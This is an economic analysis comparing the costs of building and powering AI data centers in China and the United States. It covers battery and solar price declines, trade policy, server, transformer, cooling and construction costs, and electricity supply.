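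Changes in raw material costs alone can move prices as much as years of learning. In *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lu (陆, 2026) quotes an executive at the equipment maker Envision on the price of lithium carbonate, which has dropped from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000. The executive expects this drop to cut the cost of storage systems by more than 15%, about three-quarters of the reduction from a doubling of output at a 20% learning rate.

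A Chinese firm building a data center next year will save money on cheap batteries whatever the reason for the low price, but the reason affects how long the advantage lasts. Savings from better cells and larger plants will still exist in 2030, while savings that depend on manufacturers losing money will end when those manufacturers close, merge or raise prices, as Beijing has been pressing its solar firms to do.

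### Who got the savings

BloombergNEF's regional pack prices for 2026 show how unevenly the gains have spread:

| Region | Price per kWh, 2026 | Premium over China | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $88 | – | +2% |
| India | $121 | 38% | +3% |
| Europe | $130 | 48% | −4% |
| North America | $145 | 65% | +16% |

The order was different a year earlier. In 2025, North American packs cost 44% more than Chinese ones and European packs 56% more, according to Grover's *Stationary Storage Leads Price Drop as Li-Ion Packs Fall 8%*. Manufacturing experience cannot have changed that much in twelve months. North American prices rose by about $20 because of tariffs and the cost of building up local production, while European prices fell because buyers there had more suppliers and better access to Chinese batteries. US policy therefore caused most of the recent widening of the American gap,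 and Washington could undo much of it.

The table also exaggerates the price difference for any one kind of battery. The average LFP pack costs $88 worldwide, the same as the average pack in China, where LFP dominates. European and American packs cost more partly because of a preference for more expensive chemistries.

The price gap between China and America is wider for complete storage systems, which add power converters, cooling and software to the batteries. Lu reports that Chinese systems cost about half as much as American ones in 2023 and about a third as much in 2025. Competition inside China helps explain the gap, since the ten largest suppliers had only 47% of a sample of domestic tenders. Trade barriers kept most of the resulting price cuts from reaching American buyers.

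In solar, the United States has put duties on Chinese cells and modules since 2012 and extended them in 2025 to four Southeast Asian countries where Chinese firms had built factories. American buyers have recently paid two to three times the price elsewhere, but modules are a small part of the cost of a finished plant. A plant at IRENA's world average cost of 69 cents per watt includes about 10 cents for the module. Tripling the module's price would raise the plant's cost by 29%, to 89 cents. The rest of the American cost disadvantage comes from labor, permits, grid connections and financing, which tariff changes would not remove. Europe dropped its minimum import price for Chinese modules in 2018 and has since bought them at close to Chinese prices.

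China has begun to hold back some of the spillover. In July 2025 its commerce ministry began requiring an export license for the technology used to make LFP cathode material, which makes it harder for a Chinese firm to build a state-of-the-art LFP plant abroad. Lu reports that China is also phasing out its refund of value-added tax on exported batteries, which fell from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and ends on January 1, 2027. This will raise prices for foreign buyers but not for Chinese buyers, who never received the refund.

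### What carries over to a data center

Some of the equipment around AI chips, such as backup batteries, power converters and cooling units, resembles battery packs and solar modules in that factories build it in large numbers to standard designs. Chinese buyers can expect to pay clearly less for this equipment than American buyers do. The size of this gap depends more on trade policy than on accumulated manufacturing experience, as the swing in North American pack prices shows. An American company that badly needs Chinese batteries can pay the tariff or lobby for an exemption.

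Building AI data centers won't speed up the learning much either. Suppose the world built 50 gigawatts of data centers in a year and gave each one enough batteries to run for an hour. That would take 50 gigawatt-hours, about 3% of the roughly 1.7 terawatt-hours of batteries the world is on course to use in 2026. Demand from cars and grid storage determines how fast battery costs fall. The time scale is also a problem, because solar's cost decline took three decades, while the export controls are four years old and AI firms plan a year or two ahead.

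The solar experience applies less well to data center buildings and electrical work, which lack the small, uniform units that made site work on solar plants cheaper. Each site has its own grid connection and climate, and designs change with each generation of chips. Prefabricated power and cooling modules move some of that work into factories, where the solar experience applies better.

The way China rose in solar panels and batteries is the part of their history that applies least to chips. Chinese firms entered solar by buying complete production lines on the open market, and they adopted a battery chemistry that its owners had made available for almost nothing. The most advanced chipmaking tools are under export controls, so Chinese firms can't buy their way into making advanced chips, the most expensive part of a data center, as they did with solar modules.

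Overcapacity may help China more than low prices do. A country with idle production lines can get transformers or battery cabinets quickly when a project needs them, and a firm racing to bring chips online may care more about a six-month delay than a 30% markup. But this advantage can disappear, as it did for storage batteries in 2026, when Chinese demand alone was enough to tighten supply.

The money saved on solar panels and batteries is small compared with the cost of chips. A 100-megawatt-hour battery, which could run a 100-megawatt data center for an hour, costs $5.7 million less at Chinese pack prices than at North American ones. At the $25,000 per H100 that Epoch AI's smuggling cases imply, that saving would buy about 230 chips, and a data center of that size would hold tens of thousands.

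## What an AI data center costs and which parts get cheaper with scale

The value of China's manufacturing strength across a whole data center depends on how much each part costs, whether it gets cheaper with scale, and whether American buyers can get it at the same price.

### The yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI published a cost model in May 2026 for a typical data center owned and run by an American hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Microsoft or Google). The site's servers and network equipment can draw up to 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. All the servers are Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized rack with 72 AI chips. Building and equipping the site costs $38 billion, and running it costs $0.9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With the up-front spending spread over the years of use, the total is about $8.5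 billion a year, and servers make up 60% of it.

The model turns a one-off cost into a yearly one with a capital recovery factor, the yearly payment that pays back $1 with interest over the life of the asset:

factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings and their equipment. If r is 9%, for example, these factors correspond to lives of about five and a half years and about fourteen years. A dollar spent on servers therefore adds almost twice as much to the yearly cost as a dollar spent on buildings and their equipment.

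Capital accounts for $7.6 billion of the yearly cost. Given the two factors, this implies that about $24 billion of the $38 billion went to servers and networking and about $14 billion to the facility.

| Item | Up-front cost | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Building, with its power and cooling equipment | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
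| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and other running costs | – | $0.3 billion | 4% |

Based on Epoch AI's inputs, electricity costs $590 million a year, or 7% of the data center's total yearly cost. On average, the servers and network equipment draw 71% of their 1-gigawatt maximum. Cooling and electrical losses raise the whole site's power use to 1.14 times that amount, a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the site uses 1 million kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours, or 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), at a price of 8.34 cents per kWh.

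The site costs about $13 billion a year if the servers last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. Servers and networking make up about 79% of the yearly cost in the first case and 61% in the second. A Chinese firm that can't easily replace its chips will probably run them for longer, so the building and electricity make up a larger share of its costs than of an American rival's.

### Why other breakdowns give different shares

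In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the research firm Bernstein prices the same kind of site differently, at about $35 billion per gigawatt, with 39% going to AI chips and close to a third to mechanical and electrical equipment. In *AI Value Chain*, Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raised the figure to $40.5 billion for the same Nvidia racks and estimated $47.3 billion for the newer Vera Rubin racks.

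Bernstein's gigawatt covers less equipment than Epoch AI's because it counts all the power the site draws, including power for cooling, while Epoch AI's counts only the power for servers and network equipment. On Epoch AI's definition, Bernstein's $40.5 billion would be about $47 billion. Part of the remaining difference is in the cost of the facility. Data center operators told Bernstein's analysts that it costs $12 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, and the analysts used the top of that range.

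Memory prices account for much of the rest. Bernstein's estimate for a GB200 rack rose from $3.4 million in November 2025 to $4.3 million in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from storage, which rose from about $20,000 to $832,000 per rack, partly because flash memory had become about four times as expensive. Bernstein also assumes the site draws its full gigawatt all year at 15 cents per kWh, which makes its estimate of the annual electricity bill $1.3 billion, more than twice Epoch AI's.

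Bernstein's and Epoch AI's models agree more closely on cost shares than on total cost. Racks make up 63% of Bernstein's up-front cost for a GB200 site. Converting that site's costs to yearly capital costs with Epoch AI's recovery factors raises the racks' share to 76%, the same share that servers and networking have in Epoch AI's model. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Capex Breakdown and Future Outlook* (2025) also puts servers at roughly 60% of up-front spending and forecasts that their share will rise.

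In Bernstein's figures for Vera Rubin, the racks' share of up-front cost rises from 63% to 68%, because the price per rack more than doubles while the facility still costs $15 billion per gigawatt. The new racks also do 2.1 times as much computing per gigawatt, so the facility cost per unit of compute falls by about half in one chip generation, even though no part of the building gets cheaper. A product with a 20% learning rate would need three doublings of cumulative output to match that. Buyers in China get this saving only if they can get the chips.

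### What the server price contains

Memory is the largest component cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component spending for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, took 15%, the processor 13%, and the remaining parts about 10%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

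Nvidia's chips cost much less to produce than buyers pay for them. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 70%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $30 to produce. Based on Epoch AI's cost shares, memory would be at most $19 of that $30. The other $70 covers research, software, taxes and profit. Bernstein's 2025 analysis put Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of up-front spending on the whole site. Because servers wear out fastest, that profit is a slightly larger share of the yearly cost, roughly 31%, which is more than the building, its power and cooling equipment and the electricity combined (28%).

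A lower margin on chips would therefore save more than a cheaper building. Bernstein estimated that chips designed for one customer, which carry margins of around 50%, would let the same budget buy nearly 19% more racks. A Chinese chip designer could accept a low margin too, though its chips may cost more to make.

Server prices are also rising. Morgan Stanley expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost about $7.8 million, up from about $4 million for the current generation, according to *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* (Tom's Hardware). Rasgon and colleagues estimate $9.1 million because they expect the price of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to $53 in 2027. Flash memory prices fell by about 20% a year from 2019 to early 2023, then rose elevenfold by May 2026. As with storage batteries in 2026, demand exceeded what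 factories could produce, and the shortage raised prices.

### Transformers and switchgear

Power reaches a large site at more than 100,000 volts, which servers can't use directly. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes how the site lowers the voltage and distributes the power. Large transformers in an on-site substation reduce the voltage to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts. Switchgear (metal cabinets with circuit breakers and meters) distributes the power across the site. Smaller transformers next to the server halls then lower the voltage to 415 volts.

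Transformers make up about 5% of up-front spending in Bernstein's 2025 breakdown, which works out to about 3% of yearly cost. The yearly share is lower because, in Epoch AI's figures, the average dollar spent up front adds about 22 cents to the yearly cost, while a dollar of facility equipment adds 13 cents. Such equipment's share of yearly cost is therefore a little under 60% of its share of up-front cost.

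There is no well-established learning rate for transformers, and there are good reasons to expect it to be low. The basic design, two copper coils around a steel core, is more than a century old, so cumulative output takes a long time to double. Manufacturers also build the largest units to order, because each transmission line has its own characteristics. Even among the smaller transformers on local grids, the US Department of Energy has counted more than 80,000 varieties. The units beside the server halls are more promising candidates for cost reductions. Data center designers choose sizes of 2.5 or 3 megavolt-amperes (roughly megawatts) because many industries use them, which makes them cheap and easy to get.

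The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that transformer prices rose by about 80% in five years, according to *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026). CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* cites a lower figure from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, 29% between December 2021 and early 2026, along with a 60% rise for switchgear. The two transformer estimates cover different periods and mixes of sizes, but neither shows a decline. Copper prices rose by 46% over the Cushman & Wakefield period, which explains part of the increase. The rest seems to come from a shortage. US demand for substation transformers more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, and Wood Mackenzie puts the 2026 shortfall of power transformers at 15%.

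Transformers also have long waiting times, averaging 2.5 years according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). Large transformers take three to four years, according to the Department of Energy, and medium-voltage switchgear takes 38 to 63 weeks.

Waiting for a transformer can cost more than the transformer itself. At Epoch AI's site, the transformers would cost about $1.9 billion, while the servers and networking cost about $480 million for each month of their service life. Leaving them idle for four months while waiting for a transformer would waste about as much money as all the transformers cost. Developers limit this loss by ordering transformers early and servers late, but they still lose months of computing when a transformer is delayed.

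Wood Mackenzie's analysts say that American data center companies turned to Chinese transformers to shorten their schedules, while electric utilities had largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier round of restrictions. I know of no reliable comparison of Chinese and American transformer prices, but even if Chinese units cost half as much, the saving would be about 1.5% of a site's yearly cost.

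The US government has now moved to cut off this source. On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment and gave the Energy Department power to block purchases, imports and installations that it considers a security risk. The order also covers grid batteries, inverters and backup power systems. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the order could affect more than $22 billion of imports since the start of 2025, almost all of them from China.

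The scope of Trump's order on foreign-made grid equipment is still unclear. Manufacturers want clearer rules for software and digital products whose country of origin is hard to determine (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). Attorneys quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expect higher costs and longer construction times. Chinese manufacturers expect little harm because they earn little of their revenue in the United States, according to China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026).

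The order mainly takes away US developers' quickest supplier. They still have others, because most of America's imported transformers come from countries other than China, with Mexico alone supplying 34% by value. American data centers used to benefit from whatever advantage China has in transformers by buying them, but US policy is turning it into an advantage for Chinese sites only.

### Backup power and batteries

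A data center needs backup power when the grid fails. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a cabinet of power electronics connected to batteries, takes over within about 10 milliseconds. The batteries usually last five to ten minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. A hyperscale site may have 20 or more generators of 2 to 3 megawatts each, with fuel for one or two days.

Generators and turbines account for about 6% of up-front spending in Bernstein's 2025 breakdown, and UPS systems for about 4%. Their shares of yearly cost are roughly 4% and 2%.

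Cheaper batteries would hardly change the total. Running 1 gigawatt for ten minutes takes 167 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would cost about $9.5 million less at Chinese pack prices than at North American ones, or 0.03% of the price of the site. UPS batteries have to discharge unusually fast and may cost several times the average, but the saving would still be negligible. Most of the UPS budget goes to items such as installation, inverters and rectifiers (which convert between direct and alternating current).

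Generators are an old product with no well-established learning rate. Their prices rose 33% between December 2021 and early 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield, and delivery takes 60 to 100 weeks.

Designers have cut backup costs more by buying less equipment. Traditional cloud data centers often duplicate the whole power chain because customers expect their websites and databases to stay up. An AI training run saves its progress regularly, so it can resume after an outage having lost only a few minutes' work. Data centers built for AI have therefore moved to shared reserves (Analysys Mason, 2026). If three blocks of equipment can carry the load, full duplication requires six and a shared reserve requires four, a third fewer. Engineers anywhere can copy this, so it gives neither country a lasting advantage.

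Chinese buyers also use Western suppliers. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* notes that Schneider Electric (French), Siemens (German) and Vertiv (American) hold meaningful shares of the Chinese market for power and cooling equipment. Chinese firms lead in much of the rest. If Chinese data centers still choose some Western equipment when they have many local suppliers, the local products can't be both much cheaper and equally good in every category.

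American buyers already pay tariffs on Chinese battery packs, and the August order could also block Chinese UPS units and inverters. *'Slowing things down'* (Weise and Colman, 2026) also reports targeted US levies on grid imports from China.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Older data centers remove the heat by blowing cold air over the servers. Racks like the GB200 draw about 130 kilowatts and need liquid running through metal plates on the chips. Vera Rubin racks draw 220 kilowatts.

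Cooling's share of the cost depends on what is counted. Bernstein's 2025 breakdown puts it at about 4% of up-front spending, or 2% of the yearly cost. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, excludes servers and puts mechanical work at 33% of the cost of building a liquid-cooled site in the United States, against 22% for an air-cooled one. On a $14 billion facility, 33% would be about $4.6 billion, or 12% of all up-front spending. Mechanical work is a broader category than Bernstein's because it includes installation as well as equipment.

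More efficient cooling saves money on power equipment as well as on electricity. Epoch AI's PUE of 1.14 is an average over the year, but the ratio can reach about 1.4 at the busiest moments, according to another Epoch AI analysis. A developer therefore has to buy transformers and switchgear for up to 1.4 gigawatts to run 1 gigawatt of servers and network equipment.

Cooling prices rose 32% between December 2021 and early 2026. Liquid-cooled sites still cost 7% to 10% more to build than air-cooled ones of similar size. In a Turner & Townsend survey, 83% of industry experts said the supply chain was poorly equipped to deliver advanced cooling, according to Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector*.

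Liquid cooling is more likely than transformers to get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. The technology is young, so cumulative output can double quickly, and its plates, couplings and pumps are small parts that factories make in large numbers. Nobody has established a learning rate yet, partly because the designs change with each generation of chips.

American buyers would probably benefit from this learning. Nvidia lists quick-release couplings from Envicool, a Chinese cooling company, among the products in its MGX program for server designs, so an American data center can in principle use the same parts as a Chinese one. The August order covers grid equipment and probably doesn't affect cooling, although tariffs still apply.

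### Optical networking

Large AI jobs run on thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Copper cables can carry the data within a rack, but between racks it travels as light through glass fiber. A small plug-in module at each end of the fiber, called an optical transceiver, converts electrical signals to light and back.

Copper and optical networking together make up about 13% of up-front spending in Bernstein's 2025 breakdown and about 8% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model. Bernstein counts the links within the rack as networking, while Epoch AI seems to include them in the server price. Unlike transformers, network equipment wears out or becomes obsolete as fast as servers, so spreading its price over its lifetime does not reduce its share of the yearly cost.

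China is stronger in transceivers than in any other part of the data center. Chinese firms lead the world in revenue from data center transceivers, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Data Center Vulnerabilities Exposed Amid Chinese Power Equipment Reliance* (2026). Innolight, the largest of them, had about $5.3 billion in revenue in 2025, and Bernstein's analysts show it growing by 92% a year through 2027. Output is therefore doubling in about a year, and learning should cut costs quickly when output grows that fast. However, transceivers have no well-established learning rate, and their price is hard to track over time because a new generation with twice the speed arrives every few years.

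So far, the suppliers have kept much of the benefit. Innolight's gross margin was 42% in 2025 and its Chinese rival Eoptolink's was 48%, compared with 38% for the American firm Coherent. The gap may come from lower costs or a more profitable mix of products. The analysts expect the margins to hold or rise through 2027, so competition isn't yet forcing suppliers to pass the savings on to customers in China or elsewhere.

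American hyperscalers are among the main buyers of these transceivers, and Chinese data centers have no obvious price advantage over them. That could change if the Trump administration imposes the restrictions it is considering on Chinese transceivers. American buyers would then have to find other suppliers in an already tight market, and would probably pay more.

### The building and its labor

Turner & Townsend's comparison of construction costs is the most useful because it prices the same kind of data center, an air-cooled one without servers, in many cities. In 2025, building one cost $13.30 per watt in Silicon Valley, $12.90 in New Jersey, $9.90 in Atlanta and $9.50 in Charlotte. *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Shanghai had the lowest price in the index, at $6.12. That was 36% cheaper than Charlotte and 54% cheaper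 than Silicon Valley.

Cushman & Wakefield's figures also show lower costs in China, but they are harder to compare. Its 2026 guide for Asia puts a mid-specification data center in mainland China at $7.1 million per megawatt, with a range of $5.6 to $8.6 million, according to TechNode Global. Its guide for the United States and Canada gives $8.9 to $23.3 million. Without land (7%) and contingencies (16%), which the American figure includes, that range would be about $6.9 to $17.9 million, so a cheap American site and an expensive Chinese one may cost about the same. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* puts the most demanding high-density sites at $14 to $16 million per megawatt, more than a typical American build.

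Manufacturing probably explains only part of why data centers cost less to build in China. A KPMG benchmark focused on Europe found that cost differences between regions come mainly from construction and much less from equipment prices. If the same holds for China, wages, permits and contractors' margins would matter more than the price of equipment such as cooling units.

But equipment must matter in China's case. In an air-cooled American data center, the building shell and the contractor's overheads make up only 24% of construction cost, and electrical and mechanical work makes up the rest. Even if the shell and overheads cost nothing in Shanghai, the total would be only 24% lower, not the 36% to 54% that Turner & Townsend found. If they cost half as much, electrical and mechanical work would have to be about 32% to 55% cheaper to account for the gap. That work includes the labor of installing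 the equipment, and the figures don't separate the two.

Construction has shown little learning in the United States. Costs per megawatt rose by 21% between late 2024 and 2026, while general inflation was about 5%, even though developers were building more than ever. *Asia Pacific Data Centre Construction Cost Guide 2026* (Swamy, 2026) reports that costs in Asia also rose, by an average of 10% in 2025. Local experience seems to help in new markets. Lagos was the seventh most expensive city in Turner & Townsend's 2024 index and 27th a year later, which the firm attributes to developing supply chains and skills. One city over one year is weak evidence, though, and a country that has already built thousands of data centers has less of this early learning left to gain.

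Low construction costs are the one large Chinese saving that American developers can't get through trade, because they can't import Chinese construction crews. Building in cheaper states such as Texas lowers their costs, but building in the cheapest American city Turner & Townsend mentions still costs over 50% more than in Shanghai. If the Shanghai discount applied to the whole facility in Epoch AI's model, it would cut the site's yearly cost by roughly 8% to 11%.

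That is probably an upper estimate for AI sites. The Shanghai price is for an air-cooled building, but a Chinese AI data center would need liquid cooling and dense power equipment, and few prices for these have been published in China.

### The parts compared

The shares below combine Epoch AI's yearly totals with Bernstein's breakdown of equipment costs, so they are accurate to a percentage point or two at best. Price changes are for the United States.

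| Part | Share of yearly cost | Learning evidence | Chinese price advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 60% | Rack prices rising, but peak compute per dollar up about 80% from GB200 to Vera Rubin sites | None known on Nvidia servers |
| Networking | 8% | No established rate; transceiver output growing very fast | No sign of one while US buyers can import transceivers |
| Transformers | 3% | No established rate; prices up 29% to 80%, depending on the series | No reliable price comparison; faster delivery |
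| Generators | 4% | No established rate; prices up 33% | Unknown |
| UPS and its batteries | 2% | About 9% to 20% per doubling for battery cells; none established for the electronics | Battery packs about 39% cheaper than in North America, but they are a tiny part of the cost |
| Cooling equipment | 2% | No established rate; prices up 32% | Unknown; US buyers can use some of the same parts |
| Building shell, switchgear, installation | 10% | Little sign of learning; switchgear prices up 60% | Whole facility 36% to 54% cheaper in Shanghai than in US cities |
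| Electricity | 7% | Depends on the power source | Depends on the region |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and other running costs | 4% | None established | Probably lower wages, on a small share of the cost |

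## Electricity: price, quantity and waiting time

Electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of an American AI data center, but it is the cost that China's lead in solar panels and batteries lowers most directly. A country that builds power plants quickly can also supply more electricity and connect new sites sooner. Cheaper power saves a few percent of a site's cost, but a shortage of power or a long wait for it can keep the site from opening.

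### From cheap panels to round-the-clock power

Solar plants burn no fuel, so the price of their electricity depends on construction cost, interest and sunshine. Dardour and colleagues put the average cost of building a large plant in 2025 at $533 per kilowatt in China and $1,180 in the United States. Averaged over the plant's life, the electricity costs 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in China and 6.2 cents in the United States. Chinese plants cost 12% less to build in 2025 than in 2024, but their electricity cost 7% more, mainly because financing became more expensive after Beijing replaced guaranteed prices with market ones.

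A data center runs day and night, so a solar-powered one also needs batteries and extra panels to charge them. Firm power is electricity that is available in nearly every hour of the year. Its price is the yearly cost of the equipment divided by the energy delivered:

price = [ s × (f·P + m) + b × g·B ] / (8,760 × a)

For each kilowatt of steady demand, s is the kilowatts of panels and b is the kilowatt-hours of batteries. P and B are the prices of panels and batteries, m is yearly upkeep per kilowatt of panels, and f and g are capital recovery factors like those in Epoch AI's cost model. The share of demand the system meets over the year's 8,760 hours is a.

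Carbon Brief describes a system of 6 gigawatts of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries that supplies 1 gigawatt almost constantly in the sunniest cities. Western China needs slightly more panels. If they produce 17.3% of their maximum output on average, as new Chinese plants did in 2024, 7 gigawatts generate about as much as 6 would at 20%, so s is 7 and b is 17. Dardour and colleagues supply the other inputs, including $70 per kWh for installed Chinese batteries. A 5% cost of capital over 25 years reproduces their 3.6 cents for Chinese solar and gives f = 0.071. For batteries that last 15 years, g = 0.096.

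| Yearly cost per kilowatt of steady demand | Western China | Sunny American site |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | $265 | $503 |
| Upkeep | $79 | $128 |
| Batteries | $115 | $350 |
| Total | $459 | $981 |
| Price per kWh if the system meets 95% of demand | 5.5 cents | 11.8 cents |

The American column is based on six kilowatts of panels, American prices (about $214 per kWh for batteries) and the same cost of capital. Both results are close to those in IRENA's *24/7 renewables* (2026), which ranks China as the cheapest place for firm renewable power. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) gives the study's range for sunny regions as 5.4 to 8.2 cents per kWh, against 7 to 8.5 cents for new coal power in China. The best Chinese sites are cheaper still. According to PV Tech, the cheapest of 252 solar parks could deliver firm power for about 3 cents at 90% reliability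 and 4.6 cents at 99%.

The last few percent of reliability cost the most. Intersolar's *IRENA Study Quantifies Levelized Cost of Electricity for 24/7 Supply* (2026) reports that in Las Vegas, solar with a four-hour battery can cover 80% of demand for less than 8 cents per kWh, while covering 95% costs about 11.3 cents. The extra storage is used only in rare sunless spells, so a site that can draw the rest from the grid, or combine solar with wind, pays much less.

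China is building such sites. In 2022 it launched the "East Data, West Computing" program, which steers data centers toward eight hubs, several of them in western regions with plenty of land, sun and wind. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) describes one in Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia, where a China Mobile data center began drawing power directly from a 500-megawatt solar farm in May. A 1.5-gigawatt wind farm is to supply power at night. Together the two farms should cover the 2.29 billion kWh a year that the city's data centers need, which is less than a third of what a 1-gigawatt American AI site would use.

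Building data centers near the power source also saves on transmission. In Xie (2026), *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, an independent economist in Shanghai estimates that sending power from China's western deserts to the industrial east can easily double its cost.

Further learning in solar panels and batteries would add little to these savings. If both became 20% cheaper, as they might if world output doubled, the price in the western China example would fall from 5.5 to 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would save a 1-gigawatt site about $65 million a year, less than 1% of its total cost.

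### What data centers pay

Epoch AI calculated its American price of 8.34 cents per kWh by averaging states' 2024 industrial prices, weighted by the number of data center projects in each. Prices in some data center states, such as Virginia, have since risen sharply. In *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026), Henry He, finance chief of the Chinese internet company Baidu, puts the price at as little as 5 cents in Ningxia and Gansu, 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai, and 40 cents in some parts of the United States. His American figure is nearly five times Epoch AI's average, so it is a poor guide to what large American data centers pay. His figure for Beijing and Shanghai also seems high for an industrial customer.

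The table applies these prices to the yearly power use of Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site.

| Price per kWh | Where it applies | Yearly electricity bill | Change in total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | Ningxia and Gansu | $0.36 billion | −3% |
| 5.3 cents | New gas plant in the United States | $0.38 billion | −3% |
| 8.3 cents | American average, 2024 | $0.59 billion | – |
| 11.3 cents | Firm solar power in Las Vegas | $0.80 billion | +2% |
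| 25 cents | Beijing or Shanghai, according to He | $1.8 billion | +14% |
| 40 cents | Most expensive parts of the United States, according to He | $2.8 billion | +26% |

Paying the western Chinese electricity price instead of the average American one cuts the total cost by about 3%. An American developer with its own gas plant could save almost as much. Dardour and colleagues estimate that power from a new American plant costs about 5.3 cents, even though a turbine shortage has doubled construction costs.

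Xinhua cites industry estimates that electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's operating costs. Epoch AI's model is consistent with this, with electricity making up about two-thirds of the $0.9 billion spent on running the site. Operating costs exclude the servers and the building, which account for nearly 90% of the total cost.

He's estimate that power can make up about 35% of inference costs is harder to reconcile. Electricity at Epoch AI's site would have to cost about 60 cents per kWh to reach that share. The figure might hold for old chips whose purchase cost has been recovered, or for chips that need far more power to do the same work.

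Operators can also move work to cheaper hours. Power prices have gone negative on sunny, windy afternoons in Shandong and Sichuan, and Chinese experts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) want data centers to shift non-urgent jobs into those hours. Shifting work suits a site with spare chips. But at Epoch AI's site, the servers and network equipment cost about $660,000 an hour whether or not they are working, while electricity costs about $68,000, so a company that is short of chips gains nothing by switching them off to wait for cheap power.

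### How much power each country is adding

*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China also added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, and Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) reports that its additions since 2021 exceed all the capacity the United States has ever built. BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3,400 gigawatts over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States. Beijing's target for 2026 to 2030 is lower, at 1,500 gigawatts, but China would pass it in under three years at its 2025 pace.

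Solar plants and wind turbines rarely run at full output, so capacity figures overstate the gain. The solar and wind plants China added in 2025 will produce about 90 gigawatts on average, assuming its wind farms match the world average for new ones. That is still three times the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates would be needed to run every AI chip sold worldwide as of 2025, including cooling and other overhead.

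China's AI chips need only a small part of this capacity. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies the country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include the data center's other power use, so 2 million would need about 3.5 gigawatts. Chinese chips and older Nvidia models use more power for the same work, but even three times that power would be only 2% of the capacity China added in one year.

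Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, more than three times what it expects all the world's data centers to need. Using all of that capacity for AI data centers would take far more chips than China can get. The servers alone would cost about $6 trillion, assuming 1.4 gigawatts of supply for each gigawatt of servers and Epoch AI's American prices.

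Forecasts differ widely on how much of China's new power will go to data centers. BloombergNEF expects them to cause 6% of the growth in Chinese electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, against 38% in the United States. China's National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 billion kWh in 2030, up from 170 billion in 2025, which would raise its share of national consumption from under 2% to about 6%. Those figures imply that computing will cause roughly a quarter of the growth in demand. Wood Mackenzie's *Powering China's data centres* (Flowers and Thompson, July 2025) forecasts 479 billion kWh for 2030. If the official projection is right, China will have less spare power than BloombergNEF's comparison suggests, though still plenty.

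China has enough power to run many times as many chips (W / w) as it has (S). More electricity therefore won't increase its compute unless it obtains more chips or uses ones that need much more power.

### How long a connection takes

In the United States, the problem is often the wait for power. Some utilities have told data center developers that a grid connection will take years. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years to build. Developers who want to generate their own power need gas turbines, and many models now take five to seven years to arrive.

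Wood Mackenzie expects grid operators to serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 gigawatts of connections that data center developers have requested, according to an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (Li 2026, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*). That share would still be about 280 gigawatts, roughly nine times what all the AI chips sold by 2025 need. Developers also tend to apply in several places for a single project, so requests exceed what they intend to build.

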